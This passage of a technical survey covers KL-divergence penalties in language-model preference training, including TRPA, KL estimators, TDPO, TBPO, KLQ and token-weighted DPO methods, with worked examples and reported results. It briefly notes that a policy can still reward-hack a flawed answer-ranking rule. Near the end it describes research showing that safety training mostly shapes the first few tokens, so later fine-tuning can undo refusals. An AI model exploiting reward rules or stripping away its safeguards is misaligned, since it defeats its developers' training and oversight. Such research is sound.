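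In their experiments at $\beta=0.05$, lowering the mixing weight $w$ raised performance and made answers longer, until at $w=0$ the answers became needlessly long and 8% lacked an end-of-sequence token. The formula implies this pattern if a lower $w$ acts mainly as a weaker reference penalty.

### A fixed reference with a penalty on each step

Trust Region Preference Approximation (TRPA), which Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, designed for reasoning tasks, also uses two earlier models. Despite its similar name to TR-DPO, it never changes its reference model. For each prompt, the previous policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ writes several answers, which fixed rules sort into four levels according to format and correctness. Answers from different levels form preference pairs, and the loss is

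$$-\log\sigma(\beta_c\,m)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The margin $m$ in the first term compares the policy with the fixed reference model, as in DPO. The second term compares the policy with the previous policy and is a step limit in the original sense. The weight $\beta_c$ is larger when the chosen answer belongs to the top level.

Su and colleagues prove a bound on how much the preference loss can worsen when the policy moves away from the one that generated the answers. The bound contains the square root of the largest KL over all prompts, but the loss uses the average KL without the root. The difference is large for small steps, since the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. The guarantee of steady improvement therefore motivates the method but doesn't strictly apply to it, much as with TRPO.

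On puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, TRPA raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M from 19% to 94%. It outperformed GRPO and gave shorter answers than online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs without the step penalty. The comparison with online DPO does not isolate the penalty's effect, because online DPO also lacks the uneven $\beta_c$. With a uniform $\beta$, TRPA ended below GRPO, so its success depends largely on giving more weight to correct answers. Su and colleagues claim that using preferences instead of rewards eliminates reward hacking, but a policy can still exploit a flawed rule for ranking answers.

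Su and colleagues also tracked the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers on puzzles with three people. Both rose for the first 1,600 steps. After that, the log-ratio of rejected answers fell while that of preferred answers kept rising. They attribute this to the fresh answers, which change as the policy changes.

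## Penalties applied at every token

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback already applies the reference penalty token by token. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the reward for the token at position $t$ as

$$\hat r_t=r^{\mathrm{RM}}_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})},$$

where $r^{\mathrm{RM}}_t$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer at the last position and zero at all others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same arrangement.

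Suppose a four-token answer scores 2, its tokens have log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1, 1.5 and 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The four rewards are −0.02, 0.01, −0.15 and 1.96. They add up to 1.80, which is the score minus $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio.

Splitting the penalty this way still does not limit individual tokens, since only the total counts. It does identify which tokens incurred the penalty. *Back to Basics* (2024) points out that the score, by contrast, arrives only with the end-of-sequence token. *From r to Q* (2024) notes a related mismatch between the reward model, which treats a whole answer as one choice, and PPO, which optimises each token separately.

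### One sampled token or the whole vocabulary

The log-ratio of the sampled token is only an estimate of the KL divergence at that position, which averages over every token in the vocabulary. Trainers use three such estimates, known as k1, k2 and k3. With $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token, they are

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

The next table applies them to a vocabulary of three tokens, for which the exact KL is 0.085 nats.

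| Sampled token | Policy | Reference model | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.391 | 0.054 | 0.076 |

The k1 estimate is right on average but very noisy, and here it has the wrong sign 30% of the time. The extra term in k3, $\rho-1$, averages zero under the policy, so k3 has the same average as k1. However, k3 is never negative and varies much less here. The k2 estimate is slightly biased.

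The advantage of k3 disappears when the policy gives very low probability to a token that is likely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The KL is 0.69 nats, but k3 is 0.19 in about 999 of every 1,000 samples and 493 in the other. Its standard deviation is about 16, compared with 0.2 for k1.

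*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) avoids this source of noise by computing the exact next-token KL at each sampled prefix. In both examples, the standard deviation at that position would fall to zero. However, the trainer then needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Some noise also remains because the prefixes are still sampled.

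### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the KL does not guarantee an accurate gradient. The policy affects the average in two ways, by changing the values being averaged and by changing which tokens it samples. For an unbiased estimate $k$, the gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Subtracting $k$ from the reward treats it as a fixed number, so training uses only the second part of the gradient. If $k$ is added to the loss instead, it is differentiated for the tokens already sampled, which gives only the first part. PPO usually puts the penalty in the reward, while GRPO popularised putting k3 in the loss.

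The next table shows the penalty's average effect on each token's pre-softmax score, per unit of $\beta$, in the three-token example. The policy has moved towards A, so the penalty should lower A's score and raise the others.

| Estimate and position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | −0.176 | +0.098 | +0.078 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.200 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
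| k3 in the reward | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.022 |

Tang and Munos derive the first three rows in general. Differentiating k1 gives $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero, so using k1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient of the KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of its value. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. On average, this gradient comes entirely from the term $\rho-1$, which was included only to reduce noise.

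Putting k3 in the reward moves the policy the wrong way because the average gradient is that of the reverse KL minus the forward KL. The forward KL can grow without limit while the reverse KL stays small, so training can keep lowering this difference by driving down the probability of tokens that the reference model often produces.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with fresh answers at every step and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$, and putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better models. At $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and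 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance, but the algebra above suggests a more specific cause. Their comparison of the two stable choices is less conclusive because both did better with a smaller $\beta$, so whichever restrains the policy less at a given $\beta$ would also tend to score higher. When Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama model on mathematics and plotted reward against KL, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves. Tang and Munos suggest that the two directions of KL hardly differ when the policy is this close to the reference model.

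The choice mattered more when the policies were further apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the KL between them. With k3 in the loss, this KL hardly fell, while the correct token-level gradient lowered it steadily. A gradient for the whole answer did better still, because it accounts for how early tokens affect later divergences. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a token-level loss leaves out the larger divergence after "No" and pushes the policy from "Yes" towards "No" 28% too strongly. PPO can correct this by adding the later log-ratios to each token's return.

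*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes k3+, an estimate with the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. This gives the correct direction at each position but omits the effect on later tokens. If the answers come from a previous policy, all these gradients are biased. Shah and colleagues note that reweighting by the probability ratio of the whole answer would remove the bias but add a great deal of noise for long answers. In their tests with such answers, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss again trained stably.

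### Token-level DPO

DPO has no reward to which a trainer could attach a penalty at each token. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore derive a preference loss, TDPO, from a separate objective at every prefix $s$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[A(s,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

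Let $Q(s,z)$ be the average final reward if token $z$ follows the prefix and the reference model writes the rest. $V(s)$ is the average before the token is chosen, and the advantage is $A=Q-V$. The best policy is the usual reweighting, now of next tokens, which gives

$$Q(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

A token's advantage is the change in expected reward that it causes. The advantages in a complete answer add up to the answer's reward minus $V(x)$, the expected reward before the first token. Both answers in a pair have the same $V(x)$, so the difference between their summed advantages equals the difference in reward used in the Bradley-Terry formula.

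DPO's normalising term cancels between the two answers, but here every prefix has its own $Z(s)$, and once the answers differ, so do their prefixes. Zeng and colleagues instead cancel the term within each advantage. Averaging $Q$ over the reference model's tokens gives

$$V(s)=\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big),$$

and subtracting this from $Q$ leaves

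$$A(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The objective penalises reverse KL, but forward KL enters the loss because $V$ averages over tokens from the reference model. Let $F_c$ and $F_r$ be the sums of these forward KLs over the prefixes of the chosen and rejected answers. With $m$ as the margin, the loss for the first version is

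$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO1}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m-(F_r-F_c)\,]\big).$$

For $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 10 nats, $F_r=6$ and $F_c=2$, the modelled preference is 0.65, compared with 0.73 under DPO, so the pair has a larger gradient.

This loss also falls when $F_c$ rises, so it encourages the policy to move away from the reference model along the chosen answer. The second version removes that incentive with a stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, which makes the trainer treat $F_c$ as a constant. It also adds a weight $\alpha$:

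$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO2}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m-\alpha(F_r-\mathrm{sg}(F_c))\,]\big).$$

The gradient is proportional to $\nabla m-\alpha\nabla F_r$, so each nat of forward KL along the rejected answer cancels $\alpha$ nats of margin, regardless of $\beta$.

If the reference model assigns probability $q$ to a rejected token, the forward KL eventually rises by $q$ nats for each further nat that the token's log-probability falls. The penalty sets a lower limit on the token's probability only if $\alpha q$ exceeds 1. For $q=0.9$ the limits are as follows.

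| $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability worth reaching | none | none | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.875 |

TDPO2 with a small $\alpha$ therefore slows the fall but doesn't stop it, while a large $\alpha$ keeps the probabilities of common tokens in rejected answers almost unchanged. The term applies only to prefixes in the rejected answer, so it doesn't fix DPO's lack of coverage elsewhere.

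### What the TDPO experiments found

Zeng and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. DPO's divergence from the reference model grew much faster on rejected answers than on chosen ones, and TDPO2 kept the two more even. Both versions of TDPO had a better reward-KL frontier than DPO, and TDPO2's was the best. They tried $\alpha$ values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 and found that higher values made the reward hard to optimise, which fits the limits in the table. They used 0.5 in the other experiments.

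They then trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic-HH dialogue data. Accuracy measures the quality of generated answers relative to the chosen ones, and entropy measures the variety among 25 answers to each prompt.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a forward KL penalty | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO2 did best on both measures. But the table has only one result per method, so it can't show whether DPO with another $\beta$ would have come closer.

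Later comparisons by groups proposing rival methods found smaller and less consistent gains from TDPO. *TGDPO* (2025) found TDPO very close to DPO. In one set of tests, TDPO was slightly ahead on two win rates (11.0% against 9.9%, and 11.7% against 10.2%) but behind on a third (15.7% against 19.5%). *AlphaDPO* (2024) used TDPO's KL difference in its own loss for Llama3-Instruct 8B and reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.9%, compared with 52.8% for TDPO itself. An estimate based on the whole answer did better, at 58.7%. The paper's explanation is that token-level calculations are prone to large errors when the reference model is poor.

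### Preferences between single tokens

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object that TDPO still models a preference between whole answers and only distributes it over the tokens, leaving the policy's optimality at each prefix implicit. TDPO1's loss depends on the sum of the advantage differences across positions, so differences of 3, 0 and −1 give the same loss as three differences of 2/3.

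Preferences over all possible answers would determine every token's advantage, because the advantages at each prefix must average to zero under the reference model. But a single pair per prompt leaves these advantages largely undetermined.

The proposed remedy, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), applies the Bradley-Terry formula at every position. It compares the next token in the chosen answer, given its prefix, with the next token in the rejected answer, given that answer's own prefix. In the version called TBPO-A, the modelled preference at position $t$ is

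$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_t-(f_{r,t}-f_{c,t})\,]\big),$$

where $m_t$, $f_{r,t}$ and $f_{c,t}$ are that position's contributions to TDPO's $m$, $F_r$ and $F_c$. TDPO1 adds these terms before applying the sigmoid, while TBPO-A computes a loss at each position and averages the losses. With a logistic loss, the differences of 3, 0 and −1 give an average of 0.69 and the three equal ones 0.41, so training favours steady improvement. TBPO-Q compares $Q$ instead of $A$ and trains a small extra network to estimate $\log Z(s)$. Both versions belong to a family of losses that includes the logistic one, and in practice Nguyen and colleagues use another member of it.

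This remedy relies on the strong assumption that tokens at the same position in two answers are comparable. The tenth tokens of two answers may be unrelated, and an extra word at the start of one answer shifts every later comparison. The comparisons also stop at the end of the shorter answer. The model multiplies the token preferences to get the preference for a longer text. If two tokens each win with probability 0.9, the chosen text wins with probability 0.81 and the rejected one with 0.01, which leaves 0.18 unassigned. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a surrogate and do not claim that better local choices always make a better answer.

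They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of the UltraFeedback data and averaged scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

TBPO led on both models, and its two versions performed similarly. On conversations, TBPO often tied with TDPO but won most of the comparisons that had a winner. TDPO beat DPO on Llama but not on Mistral, where it scored 28.7 on school mathematics against DPO's 34.9. It also showed the same loss of variety as DPO, with less random token choices and more similar answers than TBPO. This casts doubt on how far TDPO's earlier advantage in entropy generalises.

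### KL-regularised Q-learning

TDPO and TBPO both score a token by how the reference model would continue from it, but after training the policy writes the continuation. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to choose A or B as its first token. After A, the reward is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and after B it is always 1. The average reward is 1 in both cases, so the best policy under TDPO's objective still chooses A half the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the best policy under the whole-answer penalty chooses A 79% of the time, because it can also learn to prefer the better continuation after A.

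Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use a value that takes later improvement into account. Their method, KLQ, writes the value of a token as

$$Q(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(z|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|s)}+V(s).$$

This has the same form as TDPO's equation, but $Q$ includes future penalties and is defined with the later tokens generated by the policy being trained. The policy generates answers, and the trainer estimates each token's value from the final score, the penalties and the current values of later prefixes. The loss is the squared difference between $Q$ and this estimate. Because the policy's probabilities are part of $Q$, fitting the values also updates the policy.

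Brown and colleagues prove that, if each fit is exact, this update matches a modified PPO that penalizes distance from both the reference model and the previous policy. If each update moves the target values a fraction $c$ of the way to the new estimates, the penalty for distance from the previous policy has weight $\beta(1-c)/c$. They used $c=1$ in all their experiments, which makes this weight zero.

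In tests with Pythia-1B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic-HH dialogue, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards, and their reward-KL frontiers differed by little more than noise. GPT-4o mini chose KLQ's answers more often than PPO's at every penalty weight. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, judged in both orders, so this is weak evidence that KLQ's more careful treatment of the penalty improves answers.

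## Different constraints for different tokens

A single penalty weight applies equally to every token, even in methods such as TDPO that work position by position. But one wrong date can make a response lose a comparison, while the punctuation after it hardly matters. Several methods therefore vary the weight from token to token. Their inventors disagree about whether important tokens should be freer to change or constrained more tightly, although the methods' training losses mostly do the same thing.

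### A separate weight at each position

Let $\beta_t$ be the weight of the reference penalty at position $t$, and let $r_t(z)$ be the reward for choosing token $z$ there. At each prefix, the objective has the same form as TDPO's, with $\beta_t$ in place of $\beta$ and $r_t$ in place of the advantage. Its solution is $\pi^*(z)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r_t(z)/\beta_t}$. If one token's reward exceeds another's by $\Delta$, the solution multiplies the reference odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta_t}$, and halving $\beta_t$ squares this factor.

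Suppose an answer gives the day of an appointment and ends with a full stop or an exclamation mark. At both points, the reference model assigns equal probability to the options. The fitted reward is 1 higher for the correct day. It is also 0.2 higher for the exclamation mark, but only by an accident of the data, since judges don't care which mark is used.

| $\beta_t$ at the day | $\beta_t$ at the mark | Correct day | KL at the day | Exclamation mark | KL at the mark |
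|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.328 | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.603 | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.328 | 0.52 | 0.001 |

The two rewards here are independent, so changing the weight at one position doesn't affect the best probabilities at the other. In general, a token's value depends on what is likely to follow it, so changing a later weight also changes the best probabilities at earlier positions.

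### Arguments for more freedom and for less

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO wastes KL divergence on tokens that don't matter. The proof assumes that the true reward depends on only a few critical tokens, that DPO's fitted reward still moves the policy at other tokens, and that TI-DPO, the proposed method, gives those other tokens weights close to zero. If the total KL is fixed, any KL used on the other tokens leaves less for the critical ones.

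In the example, this waste is small. Moving the 0.020 nats from the exclamation mark to the day would raise the probability of the correct day only from 0.881 to 0.890. For small reward gaps, KL grows roughly with the square of the gap, so tokens with small gaps already use little KL under a uniform penalty. But an answer with 100 such incidental tokens would use about 2 nats on them, six times as much as on the day. The argument is therefore a serious one for long answers, provided the fitted reward is this noisy.

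The third assumption is weaker. A weight near zero removes a token from the loss, so the loss no longer pushes the token's probability away from the reference model's. Updates for other tokens can still change that probability, as they can for a clipped token in PPO.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, also want to give important tokens a smaller $\beta_t$, but their argument is statistical. They treat each token's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, as its true reward $r_t^*$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Among all weights $c_t$ that keep the total signal $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$ the same, those that minimise the noise in the weighted sum satisfy

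$$c_t\propto\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

A token with a reward of 1 should get ten times the weight of an equally noisy token with a reward of 0.1. If the first token's noise variance is ten times larger, the two should get the same weight. The derivation assumes that noise at different positions is independent or nearly independent.

By contrast, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, want a stricter penalty on important tokens. These tokens dominate the implied reward, so the policy can increase that reward most by changing them, and the researchers expect overoptimisation to start there. This assumes that the implied reward is unreliable at the tokens where it is largest.

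In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) also want to keep important tokens close to the reference model, but mainly to allow more variety. If only a few tokens determine the preference, the policy can vary the rest freely. Their objective multiplies the penalty by a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, so $\beta_t=\beta m$ and the best policy contains the factor $e^{Q/(\beta m)}$.

This approach depends heavily on the fitted reward being right about the tokens it treats as important. If the reward were higher for the wrong day in the example, lowering $\beta_t$ from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the probability of the error from 88% to 98%. Zhao and colleagues' formula allows for unreliable rewards through $\sigma_t^2$, but that term measures random noise. A reward that is consistently higher for the wrong token would have a low variance and receive a high weight.

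### Where the formulas agree

The conflict largely disappears in the losses. Solving the penalised problem for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives $\beta_t$ times the token's log-ratio, plus a term $\beta_t\log Z_t$ that depends only on the prefix. A preference loss based on this objective should therefore give more weight to tokens with a larger $\beta_t$, which are under a stricter penalty.

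Se-DPO's loss does the reverse. Se-DPO defines a token's credit as $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$, so an important token has a small $\beta_t$, but the loss multiplies the token's log-ratio by $\beta c_t$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a credit of 2, $\beta_t$ is 0.05, but the loss multiplies the log-ratio by 0.2. Zhao and colleagues call their loss an approximation because the terms $\beta_t\log Z_t$ don't cancel between the two answers, but this doesn't explain the inversion.

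Attention-weighted DPO multiplies the log-ratio by the same weight, $\beta|y|a_t$, in both its penalty and its loss, where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $a_t$ is the token's share of the total importance. TI-DPO also multiplies the log-ratio by an importance weight. All three losses therefore give larger weights to important tokens, regardless of which side of the argument each paper supports.

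Suppose a decisive position and an incidental one contribute to the margin, and training stops when the modelled preference reaches 0.9 at $\beta=0.1$. If gradient steps can change the two contributions independently, each changes in proportion to its weight.

| Relative weights (decisive, incidental) | Decisive position moves (nats) | Incidental position moves (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, as in DPO | 11.0 | 11.0 |
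| 1.8 and 0.2, as in the three losses | 12.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.56 and 5, from Se-DPO's stated $\beta_t$ | 0.5 | 4.3 |

The weights in the second row move the decisive position slightly further than DPO does and move the incidental one only a little. If Se-DPO's loss had matched its derivation, as in the last row, training would have moved the incidental position nine times as far as the decisive one. The loss seems sensible, but for reasons other than the one given.

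The two descriptions differ in whether the reward is fixed. If it is, a larger $\beta_t$ keeps a token closer to the reference model. But DPO learns the reward from the policy's own log-ratios, so a larger weight means a larger gradient. In the second row, the decisive position supplies 99% of the modelled preference, which shows that the weighting itself causes much of the dominance that worries Huang and colleagues.

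The next-token solution also requires $\beta_t$ to be known before the token is chosen, which Christopoulou and colleagues assume explicitly. Se-DPO's credit and the attention weights don't meet this requirement, because the credit depends on the log-ratio of the token that was written, and the attention weights depend on the rest of the answer and on the rival answer.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't solve their objective exactly. They bound the total variation distance between their solution and the true optimum by a quantity that shrinks as the weights become equal. In their data, however, the heaviest token of an answer typically has about 33 times the average weight. With answers of about 357 tokens, the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible distance, and is therefore uninformative unless every token's log-ratio stays below roughly 0.00002.

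### Finding the important tokens

TI-DPO measures how strongly each token's embedding, the vector that represents it, affects the model's top-scoring prediction at the last step. It combines these scores with a bell-shaped curve that gives more weight to the middle of the answer, to compensate for models' tendency to neglect the middle of long texts. Neither the scores nor the curve uses the preference label. A token may strongly affect how the text continues without affecting which answer people prefer, and the curve would give too little weight to a refusal or a verdict in the opening words.

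Attention addresses the question more directly, because Huang and colleagues ask the reference model to judge the two answers. They record how much the token giving its verdict attends to each token of the answers, then repeat this with the order swapped. The tokens that received the most attention were often words such as "Yes", "True" and "doesn", which can decide a comparison. But models also attend heavily to the first token of an answer whatever its content. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that token received 8.25% of the attention weight, so the researchers reset its weight to the average. This correction would also hide a first token that mattered to the judgement. The researchers do not assume that attention explains the model's judgement.

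Se-DPO uses a small network to set each token's credit from the size of its log-ratio, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, which is a rough measure of noise. This entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the tokens' measured noise. A token whose probability happens to shift early can gain weight and then shift further, creating a feedback loop. To reduce this risk, Se-DPO runs ordinary DPO for about the first 4% of training.

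SparsePO learns its masks from the reference model's internal activations while it trains the policy. It can use one mask for both the log-ratios and the KL terms in a TDPO-like loss, or a separate mask for each. The masks can be exactly zero, although the derivation requires them to be positive. With a shared mask, a zero removes the token from the loss. The printed loss gives the KL terms the opposite sign to TDPO's, even though Christopoulou and colleagues describe TDPO as the case where every mask equals 1.

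A mask or credit network trained on the preference loss can also lower that loss without improving the policy, by emphasising tokens that already favour the chosen answer. Se-DPO limits this by rescaling the credits in each answer to average 1, but the network can still shift weight between tokens.

*ConfPO* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) needs no extra network and trains only on tokens whose probability under the policy is below the average for that answer. Low probability often marks a real choice, but it also marks rare names and spelling mistakes. The method also skips a "not" that the policy predicts with high probability, even though that word can decide the meaning of a sentence. *T-REG* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has the model generate its own token rewards by comparing each token's probability under a prompt for a better answer and a prompt for a worse one. These rewards guide how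 DPO distributes credit within an answer. They can't correct a misconception that appears under both prompts.

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, look only at rejected answers. They treat a token as risky if the policy has made it more probable than it was under the reference model, and they add a penalty on the riskiest tokens to the DPO loss. In one version, a token's risk $r_t$ is its log-ratio if positive and zero otherwise. The penalty averages the risks of tokens that reach the threshold

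$$\mathrm{median}(r)+\kappa\,\mathrm{median}\,|r-\mathrm{median}(r)|,$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strict the selection is.

This rule fails whenever most tokens in a rejected answer have become less probable, which is what DPO is meant to achieve. Suppose the log-ratios are −0.5, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 1.2. The risks are 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.2, so both medians are zero and every token reaches the threshold. The average risk is then 0.26, instead of the 1.2 it would be if the rule selected only the clear outlier. A smooth version of the risk score, which the paper also allows, avoids the tie at zero.

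### Gains over uniform weights

The Se-DPO and attention-weighted DPO experiments are the most directly comparable, since both trained 8B Llama 3 models on about 60,000 preference pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. The first two score columns show win rates in percent, which are length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. The two groups used different evaluation set-ups, so scores are comparable only between rows from the same group.

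| Group and starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Instruct | DPO | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| | Se-DPO | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |
| Huang, Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 54.0 | 6.7 |
| | Attention-weighted | 60.8 | 52.1 | 7.2 |
| Huang, supervised fine-tuned | DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 6.5 |
| | Attention-weighted | 21.6 | 49.7 | 6.5 |

Both methods made large gains on some tests but not all. Se-DPO's loss on MT-Bench is the most worrying result. In a second run with preferences from a different reward model, its answers scored above 9 for writing and role-play but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. Zhao and colleagues leave this trade-off for later work.

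It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that sets each token's credit once and then freezes it. On the same Instruct model, its raw AlpacaEval win rate was 41.2%, against 40.8% for DPO and 50.6% for Se-DPO. They conclude that credit has to change during training. They also found that only 56% of the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in a DPO run were still among the largest late in the run. But the frozen version fixed its credits after 4% of training, when the log-ratios had barely moved. Freezing them halfway through would have been a fairer test.

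The length of the initial DPO phase had an erratic effect on a 3B model's scores. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 22.1 without the phase, 28.8 when it took up 4% of training, 22.8 at 20% and 25.2 at 50%. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the model did best without the phase. Differences of a few points in these tests may therefore be noise.

With equal weights, attention-weighted DPO is exactly DPO, so the comparison in the table should isolate the effect of the weights. But the DPO run used hyperparameters from an earlier paper, so part of the gap may come from tuning. Huang and colleagues found that the source of the weights mattered on the Instruct model. Combining attention from all layers lowered the AlpacaEval score from 60.8 to 54.8. Using the model's own 1-to-5 ratings of parts of each answer gave 58.0 on AlpacaEval but 61.4 on Arena-Hard, well above the attention version. That run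 trained for five passes instead of one and used only about 10,000 pairs because the model often failed to reproduce the answers it was rating.

TI-DPO has the clearest test of the token weights themselves. The full method also includes a loss that pulls newly generated answers towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The scores below are averages over the six categories that Yang and colleagues report for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

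| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |
| Uniform weights | 56.6 |
| Without the additional loss | 58.3 |
| Full TI-DPO | 60.7 |

Replacing TI-DPO's importance weights with uniform ones removes about 60% of the gain, and random weights do even worse, so the pattern of weights seems to matter. Across three base models and six benchmarks, TI-DPO averaged 62.3, against 57.7 for DPO and 62.1 for GRPO. But when Huang and colleagues ran TI-DPO, it raised their supervised fine-tuned model's AlpacaEval score only from 9.2 to 9.9, while DPO raised it to 22.9. The benchmarks and settings differed, but the discrepancy is large enough to cast doubt on how well TI-DPO transfers.

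The SparsePO experiments used older and smaller models. When GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews, the learned masks let it move much further from the reference model with little loss of reward. A fixed mask based on the reference model's activations reached higher rewards than DPO at moderate KL. With Pythia 1.4B trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average score on a set of reasoning and instruction tests was 6.65 with a shared mask, 5.74 with DPO and 5.71 with the first version of TDPO. The supervised model scored 7.22, so preference training lowered the average in all three cases, but least with the shared mask.

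Masks were less useful for code, where almost any token can break a program. After training on Python problems, StarCoder-1B solved 64.8% of problems within 100 attempts with the shared mask, compared with 62.4% with DPO, on the benchmark that supplied the training problems. On another benchmark, it solved 42.7% with the mask, compared with 46.3% with DPO.

Ji and Wan tested their method on Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They report a win rate of 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which is a relative gain of 10.6% over DPO. They also report a score of 7.73 on MT-Bench, 0.25 more than T-REG. The method adds a penalty to an unchanged DPO loss, so these gains don't show whether reweighting the log-ratios would help.

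### First tokens and critical tokens

Some tokens matter because of their position. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers to harmful requests. Once an answer begins with a refusal, the rest usually continues the refusal, so later fine-tuning can undo the safety training by changing only those first tokens.

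Their remedy is a supervised loss with a different constraint at each position. With $\ell_t$ as the token's log-ratio against the safety-trained model, the loss for each token is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\ell_t).$$

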